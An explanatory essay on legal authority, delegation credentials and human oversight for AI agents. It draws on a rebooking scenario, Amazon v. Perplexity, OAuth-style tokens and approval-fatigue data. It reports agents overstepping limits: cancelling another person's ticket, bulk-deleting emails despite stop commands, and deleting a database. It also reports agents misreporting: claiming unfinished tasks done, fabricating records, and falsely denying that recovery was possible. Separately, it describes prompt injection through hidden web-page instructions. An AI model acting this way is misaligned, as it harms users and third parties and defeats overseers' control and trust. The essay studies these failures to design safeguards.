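Ratification would make little difference to the airline, which could rely on the appearance of authority anyway. It matters more for any complaint Ana has against the supplier of the AI agent, because a principal who ratifies normally gives up her claim against the legal agent who exceeded his authority. The doctrine is easy to apply to AI agents because, on the agent's side, it requires only that the agent acted. It is harder to ensure that the user knows what was done. An AI agent can take dozens of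 steps in one run and mention only two in its summary, and a user who never heard about a step has not approved it by keeping quiet.

### Passing the task on

A legal agent may not normally hand her task to somebody else without the principal's permission, because the principal chose her. The custom of a trade can imply permission. If she appoints a helper, called a subagent, she is responsible to the principal for what the helper does.

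Ana's AI agent might similarly pass the rebooking to another AI agent, run by a travel website. The human rule that no helper can receive more authority than Ana gave still makes sense, so her $200 limit should apply to the second agent too. But the rule also makes an agent responsible for its choice of helper. Ana's AI agent can't be responsible to her for that choice, so a company has to be. If different companies run the AI agents in a chain, each can blame the next, and Ana may not know their names. A provider that lets its AI agent recruit others should accept responsibility to the user for the whole chain, much as a travel agency would.

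### Loyalty and obedience

A legal agent must act for the principal's benefit, not the agent's own. If you send someone to buy a hundred widgets for $10,000 and he gets them for $9,000, he may not keep the difference. Riedl and Desai note that this duty spares a principal from spelling out every instruction.

The company that deploys an AI agent has financial interests, even though the agent itself has none. Suppose that a user asks for a product under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, but she will probably never hear of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Companies can easily arrange it because they routinely place their own instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of what the user types. Riedl and Desai cite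 OpenAI's specification of February 2025, under which its models prioritise platform and developer instructions over the user's.

The same ranking complicates the duty of obedience. A legal agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and stay within her actual authority. An AI agent usually follows instructions too, but because it was trained to, not because it owes anyone a duty. When instructions conflict, it may be built to put the company's first.

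Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty to the values they train into AI agents. This would help against accidental disloyalty, but would do much less against a company that has been paid to steer its customers, since the same company controls the training and the system prompt. A legal duty on the company and disclosure of any such deals look more promising. Principals have traditionally kept their agents in line through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that these may not work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and assign liability for it.

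### Ben's ticket

Ben's case is different because his rights are at stake, and a principal can delegate only what she is entitled to do herself. Ana had no right to cancel Ben's ticket, so she could not authorise the AI agent to cancel it. If she had typed "and cancel Ben's ticket too", she would have been more to blame, but the agent would still have had no authority over the ticket. She also cannot ratify the cancellation on his behalf.

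The airline can't use Ana's conduct against Ben either, since apparent authority has to come from the person it would bind. If Ben had let Ana make and manage a joint booking for both of them, the airline could argue that he had made her look entitled to cancel. If he had booked for himself, and the AI agent reached his ticket through a login that gave it more access than it should have, he did nothing for the airline to rely on, and the cancellation should not bind him. On the instrument view, Ana herself cancelled a ticket that was not hers, so Ben at least has a person to question.

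### When the state must agree

Some acts need a further kind of authority. A patient can ask for a new supply of her pills and a company can offer to arrange it, but only someone with a licence can authorise the prescription. A licensing body checks competence in advance, limits what the licence-holder may do, and can withdraw the licence.

In 2026 Utah began a trial of AI prescription renewals in which physicians' review is arranged in stages. Hospitals similarly let trainee doctors do more alone as their supervisors see how they perform. The comparison supports extending authority step by step for one narrow task. It is weaker as a reason to rely on past performance, because a company can replace the model behind its AI system overnight, while a trainee remains the same doctor from year to year. The state can then infer much less from the system's earlier record. A permit of this kind should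 therefore cover a particular version of the system, with a new period of review after any major change. The company would also have to answer to the licensing body, as a doctor does.

### When the platform refuses: Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent often works inside a computer system that neither its user nor its provider owns. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent's access to such a system when the user has permitted it but the system's owner has not.

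Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent that the courts call the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how it works. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

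Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The federal act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. She held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on the Power Ventures case, in which Facebook could shut out a company even though Facebook users had shared their logins with that company. The appeal court suspended her order while it considered the case.

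On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, overturned the order. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. The judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had never communicated with Amazon's, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeal ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

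The court decided who had accessed Amazon, not whether the user's consent overrides the platform's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and that Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could keep regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray expect that an AI agent whose provider's servers contact the website directly might fare worse.

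In comments on McCarthy's post, the blog's host, Eric Goldman, asks what this means for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they are also the ones breaking its rules. He compares two older cases that support different answers. In one, the court treated the customers of a remote video recorder as the people who made the copies, because they pressed the button. In the other, Ticketmaster won against the maker of software that ticket brokers apparently ran for themselves. He suspects that courts will have to examine how much each provider helps its users, and that the results will be inconsistent.

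Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that data from its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon had just begun to block Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

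At a hearing in the case on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

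A platform's consent to the use of AI agents is separate from the authority that Ana gave hers. If her airline's terms forbid AI agents, she may have broken them, and the airline may still be able to hold her to the cancellation. Its position would be weaker if it had recognised the AI agent, objected to it and processed the request anyway.

The dispute also shows a drawback of the disclosure that Riedl and Desai recommend. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, but platforms can easily block an AI agent that does, and they have mixed motives for doing so. Amazon cites security. Perplexity replies that Amazon dislikes AI agents because they don't look at advertisements.

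In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an AI agent to do what she could already do by hand. They compare three answers using an economic model in which the user, the provider and the platform each invest before they know how they will share the gains, and then bargain over them.

- If the platform decides, it can threaten to block the AI agent once the others have spent their money. They expect this, so they invest too little.
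- If the user decides, that threat disappears. But the provider doesn't bear all the costs that its AI agent imposes on the platform and on other people, so it spends too little on safety.
- Under certification, the platform must admit an AI agent that meets set standards, including explicit authorisation, an auditable record and the user's power to revoke access. It may refuse any other.

Certification does best in Zhang and Xu's simulations, which they call illustrative and which do not estimate effects in any real dispute. The result also depends on someone being able to check the standards reliably. Still, a certified AI agent could openly identify itself as an AI, because the platform could no longer exclude it merely for being automated. Zhang and Xu think the case for user control is stronger in shopping than in messaging, where an account contains other people's words. None of their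 three arrangements would let an account holder delegate more than her own privileges, so none would have given Ana's AI agent any right to touch Ben's ticket.

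## Turning authority into software permissions

Ana had no right to let her AI agent cancel Ben's ticket, but the airline's computer carried out the cancellation because it checked only whether the login could reach the booking. A permission is what a computer system technically lets an account or program do, whereas authorisation comes from a person entitled to grant it. Ana's agent had permission to cancel the ticket but no authorisation. Someone can also have authorisation without permission, as when a manager tells a new bookkeeper to pay the bills but the bank's website rejects the bookkeeper's password.

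For a computer to enforce a grant of authority, someone has to record who granted it, which program received it, which actions it allows on which things, the maximum amount, and when it expires. Someone also has to be able to withdraw it before then.

### From passwords to tokens

The crudest way to give an AI agent access to an account is to share the password. The agent can then do anything its user can do, and the website can't distinguish the two. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar, avoids password sharing for ordinary apps. Suppose a traveller wants a calendar service to read her itinerary from an airline. She logs in at the airline and approves the request. The airline then issues an access token, a string of characters that the calendar service sends with each request. The airline can limit the token to reading itineraries,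 and can cancel it without changing her password.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent when an app asks for access, and that delegation goes only one step, from one app to one service. AI agents break both assumptions. An agent may find that it needs access to another website while the user is away, or it may pass part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth unmodified either let the agent reuse the user's token, which amounts to impersonating the user, or give it a long-lasting key that grants far too much access.

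One partial fix is for the agent to exchange the user's token for a new one that shows it is acting on her behalf, rather than impersonating her. Another lets the user approve a request on a different device from the one that made it. A third keeps the real credentials in a vault and gives the agent only a reference to them.

### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth so that a service can verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. They call this authenticated delegation. It works as follows:

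1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her AI agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so in the background. The agent has an ID token of its own, which can include a unique identifier and a list of its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and contains the agent's permissions, an expiry time and an address where services can find out whether she has revoked it.
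4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, such as an airline.
5. Before granting access, the service verifies that the tokens are genuine and still valid and that they cover the request.

The user's device computes the cryptographic signature from the token's text and a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If somebody changed a limit of $200 to $2,000 in the token, the signature would no longer match the text.

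A hypothetical case from South and colleagues shows why a token should list the agent's limitations. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If a token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

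Under this scheme, users may have to sign in separately for every service their agent visits, and the identity provider can see which services those are. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable credentials, which are signed documents an agent can carry, could reduce dependence on a central provider.

### A credential to trade up to $50,000

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, design such a credential for financial trading. Alice owns a trading program called AgentX, and she signs a credential that lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The record of this grant sits on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Software on the ledger carries out a trade only if four conditions hold:

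- Alice is the registered owner of AgentX.
- She has delegated this kind of action to it.
- The current time falls within the period she set.
- She has not revoked the delegation.

In the worked example, the period is 30 days. On day 15, AgentX is taking 280 milliseconds to respond instead of its usual 200, which might mean that someone has secretly replaced its model. Alice receives an alert and revokes the delegation while a $50,000 trade is waiting to go through. Trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes, but a revocation becomes final in about four, so Alice's revocation takes effect first and the software rejects the trade.

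On these figures, Alice has roughly nine minutes to stop the trade after AgentX submits it. If she is asleep, the trade goes ahead. The power to revoke is little use for fast transactions unless the system imposes a delay and somebody is watching. Ramil and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme can prove who is liable for a loss but can't make that person pay, except out of money locked up beforehand.

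### A credential for Ana's request

Ana asked her AI agent to move her flight to Friday for at most $200 extra. In plain fields, her credential might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Ana, whose identity the airline has verified |
| Granted to | One copy of her AI agent, with its own identifier |
| Resources | Ana's booking and no other; her saved payment card |
| Actions | Read flights and fare rules; exchange the ticket for one on Friday |
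| Amount | At most $200 extra in total, by the airline's calculation |
| Start and expiry | From now until 6 p.m. today, or until the exchange is complete |
| Revocation | Ana can withdraw the grant at any time; the airline checks before each change |
| Sub-agents | May read flights and fare rules only |
| Signature | Ana's |

With this credential, the airline would have refused to cancel Ben's ticket, because his booking is not among the listed resources. It would also have refused the $850 purchase, which was over her limit with or without a refund.

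The wording of the permissions determines what happens to Ana's own ticket. The permissions in the table allow only an exchange, in which the airline either cancels the old ticket and issues the new one together or does neither. If the credential had listed "cancel" and "buy" as separate actions, the airline would have accepted the cancellation and then refused the purchase as over her budget, leaving Ana without a flight.

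The credential could not have prevented the false statement that the fare was refundable. The agent had permission to read the fare rules, and no permission system can ensure that it reads them correctly. If Ana believes the statement, she may sign a broader credential that lets the agent cancel first, and the cancellation will pass every check even though her authorisation rests on an error.

It could also defeat the spending limit. If the Friday ticket had cost $750, an agent expecting a $600 refund would have reported an extra cost of $150, which is within the limit. The true extra cost would have been $750. The airline therefore has to calculate the extra cost from its own records. More generally, South and colleagues warn that a limit that applies inside another party's system may depend entirely on that party enforcing it.

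### A valid signature from the wrong person

If Ana had added Ben's booking to the credential before signing it, her signature would still have been genuine, and a computer that checked only the signature, the fields and the dates would have let the agent cancel Ben's ticket.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols for AI agents can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. It proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, along with machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates when the agent acts.

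A register would help Ben find out whom to complain to, but it would not by itself show that the ticket was his. To check that, the airline has to compare the credential with its own record of who holds which ticket, and ask for Ben's signature before it changes his booking. Airlines have such records, but often nobody has one for a shared folder or a family photo album, where the people involved have never decided who may delete what.

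### Broad logins and vague instructions

Many AI agents have no credential like Ana's and work inside their user's login. Zhang and Xu limit the agent to the account holder's own privileges, which protects the platform and other users but allows much more than any particular task needs. An agent that only has to change a flight may also be able to see the user's passport number and cancel next year's holiday.

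South and colleagues recommend first restricting the resources an agent can reach, meaning files, accounts and websites. A computer can enforce a list of resources without understanding the task, and the restriction still applies if someone tricks the agent or the agent makes a mistake. Restricting tasks is harder because an instruction such as "draft a financial report" doesn't correspond to a fixed set of operations.

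Ordinary language leaves much of the scope undecided. People disagree about what counts as "sensitive data" or a "private email", and a language model may interpret the same phrase differently in different contexts. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then reviews. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in a project's directories but not the financial folders. The model translates this into access to the project and a ban on a folder named "financials2023".

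The example also shows a risk that South and colleagues call contextual drift. If the rule names only the 2023 folder, it won't cover a 2024 folder that a colleague adds later. They also note that the user may miss a mistake in a long set of rules, and that an attacker may manipulate the model into writing broader rules than the user intended. The system could ask her whenever something is unclear, but people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

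### Small acts and sub-agents

Checking each act separately can miss their combined effect. None of the four conditions in Ramil and colleagues' scheme concerns how much AgentX has already traded. One of their examples treats the $50,000 as the maximum size of a single trade, in which case ten permitted trades could move half a million dollars. AgentX could also avoid the 13-minute wait by making several trades of $9,000. A running total is the obvious remedy. One airline can easily keep a total for Ana's trip, but if her agent also books a hotel and a car elsewhere, no single website has a record of the whole bill.

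Information can accumulate in the same way. An employee might be allowed to read each of a dozen documents, but an agent could draw a conclusion from all twelve that her employer would never have shown her. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a system could decide whether she may see the combined result, but they leave the question open.

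In agency law, a helper gets no more authority than whoever appointed it, and the same rule works for a parent agent that passes work to sub-agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires this at every step, obliges systems to verify the whole chain of delegation, and recommends time limits. South and colleagues add a way to handle handovers written in plain language. The receiving agent restates the limits precisely, for example as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that version before work begins.

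The rule limits each sub-agent but not all of them together. If Ana's agent may spend $200 and gives three sub-agents $200 each, none can spend more than its parent, but together they can spend $600. To keep the total at $200, the parent has to divide its allowance, or all of them have to draw on one shared account.

Enforcing the rule also requires a record of the chain, and *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format includes one that a service can verify cryptographically. A sub-agent may therefore have a working key to a website but no way to show whose authority it is acting under. Two agents running the same release of a model can also be identical, so Ramil and colleagues give each its own key and identifier. But if somebody copies the key along with the program, both copies will pass the identity check, which makes it harder to trace an act to a person later.

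### Instructions from people without authority

Even a narrow, correctly signed credential doesn't determine whose instructions the agent follows. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people other than the owner can talk to an AI agent. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and email account, and could chat with people on Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and edit their own operating instructions.

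An agent's owner was the person who configured it and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, for instance by impersonating people or hiding instructions in material the agents would read.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands, and some were vulnerable to people posing as their owners. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. Other attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge emails.

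The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example to demonstrate each. The agents also had none of the narrow permissions that South and colleagues recommend, so the results provide little evidence of how well such permissions would have contained the damage.

Part of the problem is that the name on a chat message doesn't prove the sender's authority. Signatures could help, because the software around the model could reject any command the owner had not signed. They help less with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent must read for its work. Ana's agent must read web pages written by strangers. If a page contains a hidden instruction to pick the most expensive Friday flight within the limit, the agent may comply, and the purchase will still match her credential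 in every field.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its legitimate access for someone who has none. This is a strong reason to give the program a narrow credential, which can limit what that person gains.

### What standards bodies have produced

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, as National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published earlier that month, consists largely of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The proposed project would apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents inside organisations, and would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. An airline would probably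 put Ana's agent in that excluded category.

In an August post on NIST's blog, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) warned that credential sharing, static tokens and overly broad access would "resurrect vulnerabilities" that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate (quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*).

On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens, prepared with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), they cover how long tokens should last, how to verify and revoke them, and what to log. NIST cites an attack in which intruders forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The guidelines mainly concern digitally signed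 tokens, whether a person or an automated service uses them. They should make an AI agent's token harder to steal or forge, but they don't settle how much it should allow the agent to do.

The most specific output so far is a list of ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) and three colleagues published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes are high. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, so that a planted instruction cannot widen those permissions. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

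These principles match most of the fields in Ana's credential, but NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them. *AI Identity* describes a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that published OAuth 2.0, as still at an early stage. NIST intends to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practice guide. The listing for a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration project as planned. The October principles extend to consumers, and NIST now plans demonstrations for both consumers and companies.

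## Human approval and oversight

A narrow credential would have kept Ana's agent away from Ben's booking, but it could not have settled whether she should give up her own non-refundable ticket. Software companies and legislators usually want a person to make such decisions. The agent may pause to ask for approval, or someone may watch it work or check the results afterwards. The person's authority depends on what she can see and do at the time.

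### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants. The provider, which builds or supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- keep in mind that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
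- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring the system to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains, the provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must organise it.

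The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. An assistant that rebooks flights would probably fall into neither group, so Ana would have to rely on whatever controls the company chose to build.

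Article 14 is easier to apply to a program that scores an applicant and then waits than to an agent that takes dozens of steps. Huang (2026) objects in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the article never specifies the level at which oversight must operate. An overseer could check every command and still miss what the commands would lead to together.

### When a click is an authorisation

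Suppose Ana's agent had asked "Cancel the booking and continue?" and she had pressed "yes". For this to be a real authorisation, she would have needed the relevant facts, including that the fare was not refundable and that Ben would lose his ticket too. She would also have needed enough knowledge of air fares to see why these facts mattered, enough time to read them, and the power to refuse. An employee doesn't really have that power if her manager penalises her for slowing the work down. The agent would have had to ask before the airline cancelled anything. Even then, she could only have approved cancelling her own ticket.

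Twenty researchers developed the oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It sets out similar conditions, divided between monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, notice the important parts and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that would still work in the circumstances.

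Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. A senior radiologist's expertise and full authority to overrule a diagnostic program are of little use if she has ten seconds for each scan. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A deployer that sets such targets gives the overseers it appointed a reason not to check those outputs properly.

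### Approving each step

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

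Tests of human approval are more informative when they include commands that people ought to reject. Anthropic ran such a test, and the software vendor Hyrax reports the results. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An AI classifier that judges each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

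Hyrax calls this decline approval fatigue "in precise quantitative form". But the starting figure is more troubling than the decline, because testers who had barely begun let through about five in six dangerous commands. Those early failures must have causes other than fatigue, perhaps that the commands were cryptic or that the testers lacked context or expertise. Asking people less often might bring them back to catching 17% of dangerous commands, but that is still a poor safeguard.

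Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells an agent that does more work when it asks fewer questions. The company says that business customers who adopted "auto mode", in which the classifier takes over the reviewing, ship about 25% more code changes. A detection rate also has to be judged together with the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that human approval of every command would be hard to defend as the safer option.

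In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that this is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Adding a human check behind the classifier wouldn't help much. If people caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, they would stop about 16 and let 100 run. They would probably do worse, because commands that a classifier misses may also be harder for people to recognise.

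People seem to look more closely at plans than at commands. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve commands by reflex. The figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else. But it makes sense that people are better at judging plans, because a user generally knows what she wants and may not know what a command will do.

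Experienced users were already moving away from step-by-step approval before the default changed. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed millions of interactions with its agents. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki gives the main figures:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Letting every action go ahead automatically | 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 or more sessions) |
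| Interrupting the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

These figures are compatible if experienced users stop checking every action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. They don't show that this approach is safer. People who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave, and a user may interrupt because she has changed her mind, not because she has spotted a danger.

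### Watching the agent work

A user who watches an agent instead of approving its steps must notice trouble herself, often quickly. The median turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. By January 2026, the longest sessions ran for over 45 minutes. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh examine what an overseer has to look for. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. They describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The agent can misunderstand the goal, choose a bad plan, or carry out a good plan badly.

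In one task, an agent had to classify when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging, using tracking data from videos. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, first looked at a simple graph of the left and right leg tips. These should move in opposite phase when a fly walks, so if they don't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh want designers to give overseers cues like this instead of a scrolling log of everything the agent does.

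In the same task, such a cue may reveal little. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Someone watching will probably miss the mistake unless they already suspect it and check for it.

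Even a person who notices the problem may be unable to stop the agent. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she terminated the process manually. Her commands were presumably more messages for the agent to interpret. A reliable stop control has to work outside the model, for example by ending the program or revoking its access.

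### Reviewing the work afterwards

A reviewer who waits until the agent has finished has more time and a record to read, but knowing what to check is difficult. Another of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group. It produced a tidy file with values inside the range the team had set as correct, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

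When the reviewers examined the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer. The case comes from a single laboratory and can't show how common such shortcuts are. But the output misled these reviewers at first, even though they had expertise and a known correct answer, neither of which most users have.

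Reading the full record isn't practical for everyone. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words. A user could check the two city names more easily on a map than by reading the log.

Review also comes too late for some acts. If Ana reviews her agent's work in the evening and finds that it cancelled Ben's ticket, the airline may already have sold his seat.

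### Approving the agent's own summary

All these methods become much weaker when the reviewer's only information comes from the agent under review. Ana's agent wrongly treated her fare as refundable, which made the cancellation a bad idea. If it had asked for her approval, it would have given her the same wrong information, and she would have had every reason to agree.

Ana couldn't solve this by being more careful. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors, and its summaries show signs of only 20. An approver who catches 90% of those stops 18 errors. With perfect attention she would stop two more, and the other 80 would still get past her.

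Something similar can happen in organisations even when nobody makes a false statement. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Assumptions and doubts can drop out at each step without anyone making an obvious mistake. The executive still has the authority to decide but no longer has the grounds to do so. Hill offers this as a theory and doesn't measure how often it happens.

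The problem can continue after the harm. Huang recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records from an investor's database and then created thousands of fake ones. When the investor asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him that he could not. If he had relied on its answer, he would have given up on an available repair.

The remedy is to give the approver facts from another source. The airline could produce the confirmation screen from its own records, listing two tickets to cancel, the names Ana and Ben, a refund of $0 and a new fare of $850. A second AI model would be a weaker check. It might misread the same fare rules, and if it received only the first agent's summary, it would have no more information than Ana.

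### Humanwashing and the moral crumple zone

Critics have long argued that human oversight can protect organisations more than it protects the people their systems affect. Ben Green's 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that these policies assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Worse, he wrote, they "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can answer any complaint about its software by saying that an official makes the final decision.

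That official may then take the blame. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The testers who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands would be in this position if an employer had made them responsible for the ones they missed.

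*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to the environmental claims that companies use to make their products look green. One common definition requires only human input "at some level", which could describe almost anything. Companies also have a legal incentive to use the phrase. European data-protection law gives people certain protections only when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so a company may benefit from putting a person somewhere in the process.

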